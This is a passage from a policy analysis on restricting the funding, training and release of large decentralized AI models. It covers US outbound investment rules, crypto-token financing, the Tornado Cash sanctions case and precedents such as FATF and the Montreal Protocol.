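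Even this rule would be awkward to apply because start-ups change their plans. When Prime Intellect (2024), the San Francisco company behind INTELLECT-1, announced its first funding round, it said it would build a network whose contributors could co-own the models they helped train. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes a company that now rents out computing and helps about 6,000 customers adapt existing models. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect carried out its INTELLECT-3 run in a centralized setting. Someone who invested in 2026 could truthfully say they were funding a cloud business. The investment should probably be legal unless the investor had reason to know that the company planned an unregistered run.

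### Where the money comes from

Venture capital firms have supplied most of the cash that the three best-known start-ups have disclosed.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | April 2024 | $5.5 million | Distributed Global, CoinFund |
| Prime Intellect | February 2025 | $15 million | Founders Fund |
| Prime Intellect | July 2026 | $130 million | Radical Ventures, with Nvidia, Intel and Dell |
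| Nous Research | Before April 2025 | $20 million | Distributed Global, North Island Ventures, Delphi Digital |
| Nous Research | April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm |
| Nous Research | July 2026 | At least $75 million, unconfirmed | Robot Ventures |
| Pluralis | March 2025 | $7.6 million | CoinFund, Union Square Ventures |

Sacra's company profile *Prime Intellect* names the lead investors in that company's two later rounds. Nous, which developed Consilience 40B, raised its first $20 million in seed rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investor, then provided almost all of the next $50 million. The latest Nous round is less certain. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, who said the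 company was still finalizing the deal and would spend the money on its Hermes software agent. Without that round, the total is about $228 million.

Some investors have backed more than one decentralized training company. CoinFund and Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, both backed Prime Intellect and Pluralis (Fortune, 2025). Distributed Global backed Prime Intellect and Nous. Most of these firms are American, so the US government alone could regulate much of this funding.

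Crypto tokens work differently because a network can create them to pay contributors. Nous co-founder Karan Malhotra describes paying people for idle computing as "less as a donation but more as a transaction" in crypto.news' *Decentralized AI is coming to Solana*. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on the Bittensor network, which issues a currency called TAO and divides it among 128 projects known as *subnets*. Each subnet has its own token and a pool to which the network adds new TAO. Contributors earn the subnet's tokens and can exchange them for TAO from the pool.

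Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, values the tokens that subnets have received at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Bittensor has issued about 3,600 TAO a day since it halved the rate in December 2025, and Gaspar's figures imply a price of about $279 in May 2026:

3,600 × $279 × 365 ≈ $367 million a year.

A training project that received 5% of Bittensor's payments would get about $18 million a year without having to raise venture capital. Gaspar, who works for a crypto trading firm and says he will benefit if interest in Bittensor grows, estimates the network's annual revenue at only about $17 million. Most of the money for the payments therefore comes from people who buy the tokens hoping that the network will become more valuable.

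Government grants have mostly gone to open models that researchers trained on public supercomputers. France gave the BigScience project computing time worth an estimated €3 million for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens using the publicly funded Alps supercomputer. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13 times as much as Covenant-72B. These were conventional training runs with known operators, so a government could attach conditions to the grants.

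Volunteers can also donate computing time, as they did for Folding@home. Running a 350-watt graphics card for 40 days uses 336 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $50 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. No bank would notice such a contribution, and few volunteers would think of it as an investment.

A financing rule also would not cover a company's own earnings. SiliconANGLE reported that Prime Intellect's annualized revenue had passed $100 million before its July funding round, so the company could probably pay for a substantial training run from sales.

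### The American outbound investment programme

*Outbound investment controls* forbid a country's investors from funding certain activities abroad, or require them to report such funding. The United States began such a programme on 2 January 2025. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) applies it to semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The programme covers purchases of shares, loans that can be converted into shares or carry similar rights, joint ventures, new facilities, and some investments through foreign funds.

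For AI, an investor's duty depends partly on how much computation the Chinese company used to train its system. The National Law Review gives the thresholds.

| Training computation | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Report the investment |
| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Not invest |

Investors must also report funding for systems intended for certain purposes, such as cybersecurity, even if the training run was small.

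If similar thresholds applied to decentralized projects, investors would have to report funding for Consilience and for Covenant-72B, which used about five times the reporting threshold. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would fall below the reporting threshold. Funding for these projects would not be banned, since even Covenant-72B used only a twentieth of the computation that triggers a ban.

Nobody reviews these deals in advance. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* explains that investors must find out for themselves whether a deal is legal. An investor who fails to make reasonable enquiries can be liable based on facts that those enquiries would have revealed. Without this liability, backers of decentralized projects might avoid asking what the network was training.

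The civil penalty is at most $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Unlike a free download, an investment has a price. A fund that put $50 million into a prohibited project could owe $100 million. If a fund expects a profit of r for each dollar invested and has a chance c of paying the maximum fine, the fine deters it when

r < 2c.

With the 27% chance of punishment used earlier, the fund would still invest if it expected a profit of more than 54 cents per dollar invested. But a formal purchase of shares involves lawyers, banks and contracts, so the chance of punishment could be much higher. At 80%, the fund would have to expect a profit of more than $1.60 per dollar. Willful violators also risk a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

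Treasury can also void a deal or force the investor to sell. A forced sale punishes the investor but may not hurt the project, which keeps the cash while someone else takes over the shares. Voiding the deal and recovering the money would do more to hinder a prohibited training run, provided the company hadn't already spent it.

The programme's exceptions would leave a decentralized project with several ways to raise money. Americans may buy publicly traded securities and put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in covered companies. Tokens are another problem because the rule mainly covers shares and rights to acquire them. Pluralis's investors received shares along with warrants for any cryptocurrency it might issue, according to ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI startup Pluralis raises $7.6 million in funding* (2025). A rule like Treasury's would cover the shares but probably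 not a token that gave its buyer no ownership of a company, so an agreement on decentralized training would have to name tokens explicitly.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Once Treasury issues new regulations, the programme will cover more technologies and extend to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro's government (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025). Treasury has until March 2027 to issue them, and the old rule applies in the meantime (HSF Kramer, *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). The statute lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it (Military.com, *COINS Act*, 2026).

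The amount of money available for enforcement is unclear. Congress authorized $150 million for each of two years, according to Clifford Chance (2025), but authorization only permits spending. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Treasury requested less than $10 million, with seven new staff.

### Did the programme reduce investment?

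American investment used to matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found that American investors took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the investment in Chinese AI companies that Weinstein and Luong could identify, but that total includes money from Chinese and other co-investors.

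Much of this investment had stopped before the programme began. The data company PitchBook recorded a fall in American venture investment in China from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. Investors may have been anticipating restrictions, but China's regulatory campaign against its technology companies and its slowing economy would have put them off anyway. Comparing investment before and after January 2025 therefore can't isolate the rule's effect.

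DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, didn't need foreign investors because the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, High-Flyer, paid for its research. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exception for public securities lets Americans buy them unless another rule forbids it. The programme may still have kept experienced American investors away from younger companies. Treasury argues that such investors also bring management help, contacts and prestige, which a company can't easily replace with cash.

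Companies can respond by relocating, as the start-up Manus did. In spring 2025, the Californian firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus's Chinese-founded parent, and Treasury enquired about the deal. Within months, Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The move shows that founders will go to some trouble to remain acceptable to American investors, and a decentralized project is even less tied to one place. Moving isn't always enough, however, because the rule also covers companies that are at least half owned by Chinese investors.

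### Reports and financial intelligence

A duty to report investments is much milder than a ban, and governments would learn from the reports which projects were growing. The US Treasury estimated that the American programme would affect at most 318 deals a year and cost investors $4.2 million to $9.2 million in total. That is $13,000 to $29,000 per deal, or less than 0.1% of a $50 million funding round.

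Reports from investors include only the funding they choose to disclose. To find undisclosed funding, governments would need *financial intelligence*, the analysis of payments for signs of crime. Banks in most countries must report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. The American unit, FinCEN, has used these reports to look for illegal technology purchases. In 2022, it and the Commerce Department told banks how to recognize payments for goods that Russia was not allowed to buy. Over the following year, banks filed 333 relevant reports covering nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions.

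Governments could give banks a similar list of warning signs of undeclared training, such as a new company buying thousands of chips through several intermediaries. Many legitimate start-ups would match this description, so officials would need to compare the payments with a register of chips.

Token payments are in some ways easier to follow. Bittensor's blockchain is public, so investigators can see which addresses receive rewards. They still have to link an address to a person, usually when that person exchanges tokens for ordinary money at a regulated exchange. Someone who spends the tokens directly or trades them with another individual may never create that link, and people who donate computing receive no payment to trace.

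### Pressure on foreign investors, and a supervised alternative

If a fund in a country outside the agreement financed a prohibited training run, the parties could use secondary sanctions to bar it from their banks and stock markets. Most large funds would find losing that access too costly. The COINS Act would give the US government only part of this power, since it authorizes sanctions on covered foreign companies but doesn't clearly cover third-country investors who fund them. An agreement would need to cover those investors explicitly.

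Governments could more easily keep public money out of prohibited projects by refusing them grants and telling public pension funds not to invest in them. Pension funds often invest through venture capital firms, so they would need contracts that stop those firms from putting their money into such projects. The US outbound investment rule already encourages such contracts by exempting investors in foreign funds who get a binding promise that their capital won't be used for a covered deal. Cutting off public money would have little effect on a project that funded itself with crypto tokens.

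A government could draw researchers away from decentralized training by offering cheap time on a public supercomputer to teams that wanted to train open models, on condition that they registered their runs and let evaluators test the results before release. Apertus was trained on such a facility, in a much larger run than the public decentralized projects have managed. The subsidy would attract researchers who only wanted affordable computing, but not those who objected to supervision, so the parties would still need penalties for large unregistered runs.

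### Tornado Cash: sanctioning software without an owner

Investors can be fined, but a network might eventually run on software that nobody controls. In 2022, the United States tried to sanction software of this kind called Tornado Cash, a *mixer* that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Users put currency into a shared pool on the Ethereum blockchain and later withdraw it to a new address, so observers can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In 2020, the developers gave up their ability to change or remove the main pools, which made them *immutable*.

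On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Treasury said users had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub removed the project's code, and Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money entering Tornado Cash fell 68% in the next 30 days.

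The software kept running, however. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), Anders Brownworth and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use of Tornado Cash fell sharply but partly recovered, and that some of the people who process Ethereum's transactions kept handling its transactions. According to the data firm Flipside, deposits reached about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in the whole of 2023. The tracing company Elliptic reported that year that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash after losing access to Sinbad, another mixer, which police were able to seize because somebody operated it.

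Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions in court. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that the immutable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

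Courts convicted two developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, but its pools kept working. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

A decentralized training run would be more vulnerable than Tornado Cash in most respects. A person can still use a mixer after most other users have left, although with less privacy. A 100-day training run that lost 68% of its hardware would take more than 300 days. Developers also have to fix failures and adjust the training during the run, which they can't do if nobody can change the software.

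The *Van Loon* ruling would probably not protect Bittensor in its present form. People can evidently change the software, since Gaspar describes two major changes in 2025 to how the network distributes TAO, as well as a rule for removing weak projects. According to The Block, three people control upgrades, although Bittensor intends to complete a transition to decentralized governance by the end of 2026. TAO is also property that people buy and sell.

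Governments could put pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges. If regulated exchanges refused to trade a prohibited project's token, its contributors might find mining or other work more profitable. The American exchange Kraken is the second-largest validator for TAO staked in Bittensor's general pool, where holders lock up the currency to earn a return. Most subnet tokens trade in small markets that one large seller can move. When Covenant AI left Bittensor and sold its tokens in April 2026, their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. Contributors who earned a fixed number of those tokens would have lost up to 40% of their pay.

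Finished weights are even harder to sanction than the Tornado Cash pools, because people can use their copies without a blockchain. The American sanctions statute and the outbound investment rule also both exempt "informational materials", and a developer could argue that published weights qualify. As with Tornado Cash, the authorities would have more success against the people and companies involved with the software, and they would need to act before training ended.

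### Two precedents for shared financial rules

If only one country restricted funding, projects could look for investors in another. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989. It sets standards for national financial laws and sends experts to assess how countries apply them. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. It calls on governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to countries on its "black list", such as North Korea and Iran.

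FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists work because banks treat the countries on them as risky. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Other studies found more limited effects. In a 2016 study of international payment messages, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that the number of payments grey-listed countries received fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent did not change. Olga Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no general effect on cross-border bank flows. Countries are grey-listed because they already have problems, and the effects of those problems are hard to separate from the effect of listing.

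There is better evidence that governments change their laws to avoid the lists. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (Morse, 2022) shows that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than similar unlisted countries. An AI equivalent of FATF could assess whether each country registered large training runs and investigated prohibited funding. It would probably work better on financial centres such as Singapore than on great powers. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years its members did not agree to put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

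Restrictions on cluster munitions provide a precedent that depends on investors instead of banks. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. A 2008 treaty bans them and prohibits helping anyone make them. Eleven countries have passed laws against investing in the manufacturers, beginning with Belgium in 2007, and many banks and pension funds voluntarily exclude these companies from their investments.

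In 2017, PAX, a Dutch peace organization that campaigns for these exclusions, counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in cluster munition makers. A year later, it counted 88 institutions with $9 billion. Most of this drop probably occurred because manufacturers left the business, which removed their investors from the count. Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would stop production. It blamed a political climate in which export approvals had become hard to get, so investor pressure was at most part of the reason.

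In 2020, under pressure from international investors, the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company. The pressure changed who owned the factory, but production continued. Decentralized training start-ups could similarly put a prohibited training run in a separate foundation. A financing rule would need to apply wherever the staff, hardware and code go, as well as to the named company.

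Exclusion by investors could harm an AI start-up more than it harms an arms manufacturer. When a pension fund sells shares in a large listed company, somebody else buys them and the company loses no cash. A start-up that can't find anyone to buy its new shares may be unable to pay its staff.

### Would less investment stop a dangerous project?

The case for deterring investment starts from the premise that a dangerous run costs more than volunteers can provide. At present this looks right for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and if an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing alone comes to

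29,000 × 100 × 24 × $2 ≈ $139 million.

That is slightly more than Prime Intellect raised in July 2026. A run the size of Covenant-72B would cost only about $700,000 at the same price, which one moderately rich supporter could pay. The amount needed for a given capability will also fall. If it falls by a factor of three a year, the slowest of the estimates mentioned earlier, the $139 million run will cost about $5 million after three years, less than Pluralis raised in its first announced funding. Restricting investment is therefore useful only against large runs, and most useful in the next few years.

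The argument also assumes that governments can find the investors and deter them. This is fairly plausible for venture capital, because the same few firms fund several projects and have plenty of other companies to invest in. It is less plausible for tokens, where thousands of buyers each take a small stake, and for wealthy people who support openness on principle.

Even if American investors left, others might replace them. Treasury acknowledged in its own rule that investors from other countries, including some that aren't American allies, may do so. Suppose a ban removed 80% of a network's funding and new investors made up half of the loss. The network would have 40% less money than before. If it could normally increase its training computation 20-fold each year, this would delay it by only

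ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 0.17 years,

or about two months. With five-fold growth, the delay would be nearly four months. A 90% cut would delay the network by about nine months in the faster case and 17 in the slower one. These estimates assume that growth continues at the same rate after the cut. Lower funding would probably slow the growth too, so the actual delays could be longer.

Supporters of funding controls can reply that the American programme binds only American investors, whereas an agreement would bind investors from every country that joined. If China, the United States and the main European countries all took part, a project would have trouble replacing $139 million. Even a delay of a few months would give defenders more time to prepare. But the controls would have to cover tokens, or many projects would issue more of them.

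Useful research could also suffer. For example, methods that reduce communication between computers let universities combine modest equipment. A high threshold would protect most of this work, and supervised public computing could support some of the larger experiments. But research below the threshold can still produce dangerous knowledge. If researchers learn how to coordinate 10,000 home computers to train a small model, someone else can use the method to train a larger one. Governments that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict the research itself, which would harm science much more.

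Many people build decentralized networks because they don't want a few companies to control AI. Cutting off investment would leave those companies with fewer challengers. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist, so losing these projects could matter even if they would never have caught up with the companies. The usual reply is that a handful of companies already own most of the computing, and that a public facility could give outsiders access to more computing than they have now. But if an official could refuse computing time to critics of the government, the facility would create a new concentration of power, so an independent body would need to allocate the time under published rules.

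A ban on funding only unregistered runs would answer more of these objections than a ban on funding any large decentralized run. Investors could still fund a network that competed with the largest laboratories if it accepted the same inspections and release tests. Some networks would have to make someone responsible for the run to accept these conditions, which their founders may see as defeating the project's purpose.

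## Enforcement across borders and against countries that stay out

Hosting bans, fines and funding rules work only if a government applies them. A release agreement can fail because a party cannot or will not control its own developers, because a capable country never joins, or because a party leaves. The other parties can insist that a member police its developers better, but to influence a country outside the agreement, they have to offer it benefits or penalize it for staying out.

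### A duty to pass laws

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, spent years selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through private companies in several countries. In October 2003, German and Italian officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing.

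The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires governments to pass and enforce laws that forbid any private actor to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also control exports and financing that could help someone do so. The Council used its power to bind every UN member, so no country could avoid the duty by declining to sign.

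A committee of the Council's members collects reports and arranges technical help, but it can't punish a country whose laws are weak. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. The resolution also does little when a government protects the offender. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after he confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

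A similar resolution on AI would require countries without rules on dangerous models to adopt some. The United States and China might both support it, because it would mostly restrain other countries' developers and each could veto a penalty against itself. Resolution 1540 may already cover a few models, since it extends to some technology that could help someone design biological weapons, but it would not cover a model that only helped hackers.

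### The factories that made CFC-11

The best evidence on how a treaty can deal with firms that break its rules probably comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. One of these gases, CFC-11, was used to make insulating foam, and the treaty ended its legal production worldwide in 2010.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production at the time, so someone was presumably making the gas in secret. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They estimated that China accounted for 40%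 to 60% or more of the global rise. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

Air measurements could trace the emissions to a province but not to a factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

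The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017.

The other parties imposed no penalty on China, so the case supports the Chayeses' view that publicity and help can often fix a breach. But Beijing had little to gain from protecting small foam factories, and it might behave differently towards a leading AI company. The extra emissions continued for about five years before anyone discovered them, and the damage to the ozone layer will probably be limited because they fell so soon afterwards. A similar delay would matter more for AI, because nobody could recall a published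 model.

### Local officials

The factories also show that a national government may want to comply while people in its provinces do not. Chinese local officials have long earned promotion through economic growth, so they have a reason to overlook violations by important employers. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality sensors to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them. Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution in the same period to protect their industries. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

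AI companies could expect similar protection, because Chinese cities and provinces compete to attract them and their data centres. A city government that had invested in a developer might warn it before an inspection, or accept a safety test it knew was inadequate. Provincial commerce departments also handle applications to export restricted technology, so a national licensing rule would partly depend on officials with a stake in the applicant's success.

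A treaty could require a national agency to inspect developers directly, without advance notice to provincial officials. Foreign specialists could accompany the inspectors as part of a training programme, which would be easier for a government to accept than a clause that openly expressed distrust of its officials. The same conflict of interest would arise outside China, for example in an American state whose tax revenue depended on one data centre operator.

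### What could replace air monitoring

Scientists caught the CFC-11 producers because the gas crossed borders and anyone could measure it without permission. Openly published models are similarly accessible, so an international body could test and fingerprint every large new model on Hugging Face and its Chinese equivalent without the cooperation of the developer's government.

The number of public models would make testing difficult. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the number on Hugging Face at more than two million in 2025, many of them altered versions of other models. Testers could group these versions by ancestry, examine the base models first, and then sample the most heavily altered versions. They could plausibly find a dangerous model within days.

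A model that a company trains but does not release has no emissions of this kind. Satellite images and chip sales can show that a developer has the capacity to train models, but not which models it has trained. Without inspectors or informants, other governments would probably miss a provincial developer that had quietly finished a covered model and was waiting to publish it.

### Displacement

A restriction causes *displacement* when development, funding or users shift to places it does not cover. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) quotes two speakers at a Washington event held after the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models. Saif Khan said that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, described the American industry as "frozen in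 place" while Chinese companies moved quickly.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues more generally that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. It predicts that people will use AI informally where nobody can audit it, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules.

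The evidence for this is indirect. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These figures show that people evade rules on chips and chatbots, but not what happens when developers stop publishing weights.

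How much displacement matters also depends on what people were using before. Suppose that 100 people use a supervised service, and that a restriction makes 60 of them give up the capability and pushes the other 40 to models that nobody monitors. Total harm rises only if each unsupervised user is more than

100 ÷ 40 = 2.5

times as dangerous as a supervised one. That is quite possible for hosted models, but people who download weights have no supervision to lose. If the same 100 people had been running an open model at home and 40 found an equivalent abroad, harm would fall by about 60%. The paradox is therefore a better argument against cutting off hosted models than against restricting the release of weights, unless the foreign replacement is itself more dangerous.

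Replacements for restricted models would be easy to find if even one capable country stayed outside the agreement. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, describe a growing number of intermediaries who repackage and compress published models so that more people can run them. Hardware is improving too. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than 30 laptop models due in autumn 2026 would be able to run AI models of roughly 120 billion parameters without a cloud service.

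Developers can also move abroad, though their home government may still have power over them. Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal. According to The Jerusalem Post, rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 give China a formal legal basis for unwinding completed overseas transactions. ChinaTalk reports that China's draft AI export controls would require a licence for such a sale, so a company could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters. Beijing has considerable power over companies whose founders or staff remain within its reach, but much less over an engineer who emigrates and starts a company from scratch.

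### Countries without their own laboratories

Governments that can't train a leading model often build on one that somebody else has published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from open weights, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so 23 depend at least partly on open weights.

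China's draft controls therefore caused alarm beyond its own companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described them that October as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and examined what this meant for countries that want control over their AI. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, observes that requiring licences for weights while exempting API access favours the form of access that keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider.

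Hosted American models offer no more security. *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), in Türkiye's Daily Sabah, cited the June suspension of Fable and Mythos as a reason not to run public services, health care or defence solely on foreign hosted models. Openly published models don't remove dependence entirely, since countries still want updates and the surrounding technology. Lawfare compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

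Many of these governments would see a release agreement between the United States and China as an attempt by the two leading suppliers to keep their customers dependent. Even governments without laboratories of their own could host data centres, shelter developers who had left member countries, and refuse to remove banned models from their networks, so the parties would need some way to bring them in.

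### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, and observers usually count the trade rules among its reasons.

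Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that rules like these can tip countries into joining. Suppose that a country would gain 3 by staying out, and that its trade in the affected goods is worth 10. If the treaty's members make up a share s of its market, it loses 10 × s, so joining pays once

s > 3 ÷ 10 = 30%.

Each country that joins then increases the cost to those still outside.

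The treaty also paid poorer countries to comply. Its fund started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by mid-1992, and every UN member has since become a party. Alternatives to CFCs also turned out cheaper than many people had feared, which made joining easier.

Another useful provision exempted a non-party from the trade limits if the members decided it was following the rules anyway. An AI agreement could do the same for countries that license their developers responsibly but won't sign for domestic reasons. This would also help answer the complaint that the agreement's members were using safety as an excuse for protectionism. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid discrimination between WTO members, so a broad trade ban would have to rely on the rules' exceptions for health or national security.

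### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, not individual companies, after checking whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed standards. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions specialised chips. National regulators would license the thousands of developers and handle their trade secrets, so the international organisation would not have to.

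Aviation shows how enforcement across borders can work. In January 2014, the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that India's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. India hired more inspectors and tightened its oversight, and the agency restored India's rating in April 2015. The airlines had a strong reason to want a better regulator because its weaknesses had kept them from adding flights.

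However, a certificate is a crude measure of compliance. In 2015, China had a CFC ban and a ministry responsible for it, but factories were breaking the law. An assessor who looked mainly at legislation would have approved the country. An AI organisation would therefore need to test published models itself and have some power to inspect. It would also struggle to withdraw the certificate of the United States or China, since both would probably help fund it and its members would need their chips, models or markets.

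### Can trade limits work on a free file?

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked on goods that customs officers could find and sellers wanted to be paid for. An import ban would not stop people from downloading a model's weights, and a developer that gives its model away loses no sales revenue when a foreign government bans it. Just Security notes that, despite American export restrictions, Chinese open models have spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

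Trager's rule would go further and cover products made with the help of uncertified AI. The Montreal parties considered an equivalent rule for products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible, because the finished products showed no trace of CFCs. A car whose engineers used a banned model would show no trace of it either, so importers would have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

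The members would do better to withhold things that nobody can copy, such as chips, chipmaking equipment and computing time. A country that stayed out could still download every model others had published, but its developers would have trouble training new ones. Suppose a small country earns $1 billion a year by hosting developers who have fled the agreement, and $4 billion from data centres that depend on imported chips. Losing a quarter of the data centre income would cancel out the gain from hosting the developers.

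This pressure would work on most countries today, because so few companies make advanced chips. It would weaken as a non-party learned to make its own chips. It would also do little against someone who fine-tuned an existing model on hardware they already owned and published the result from a country with no rules. To prevent that, members would depend on keeping dangerous base models from becoming available.

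### Assured access in return for joining

The parties could also offer access to the best hosted models. But a country that can download a good open model for free will compare the two, and reliability may matter more to it than quality. Suppose that the hosted model is worth 10 a year to a country, that there is a 20% chance each year that the supplier cuts it off, and that a sudden cut-off would cost 30. The hosted model is then worth

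10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4.

A weaker open model worth 7, which nobody can switch off, is the better choice. If a guarantee reduced the chance of a cut-off to 5%, the hosted model would be worth 8.5 and the country would prefer it.

The American government has made such a guarantee harder to believe. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a warning that the government's June order could undercut its effort to promote American AI abroad. After that order, a promise from one supplier would probably not be enough.

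Nuclear energy offers a model for a more credible guarantee of access. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply is interrupted. An AI agreement could similarly place copies of several advanced models in data centres in neutral countries, under joint supervision. Members that followed the agreement would keep their access even if the developer's government ordered a suspension. Developers would resist this because each additional copy increases the risk of theft. The United States would also give up a source of influence it has just used.

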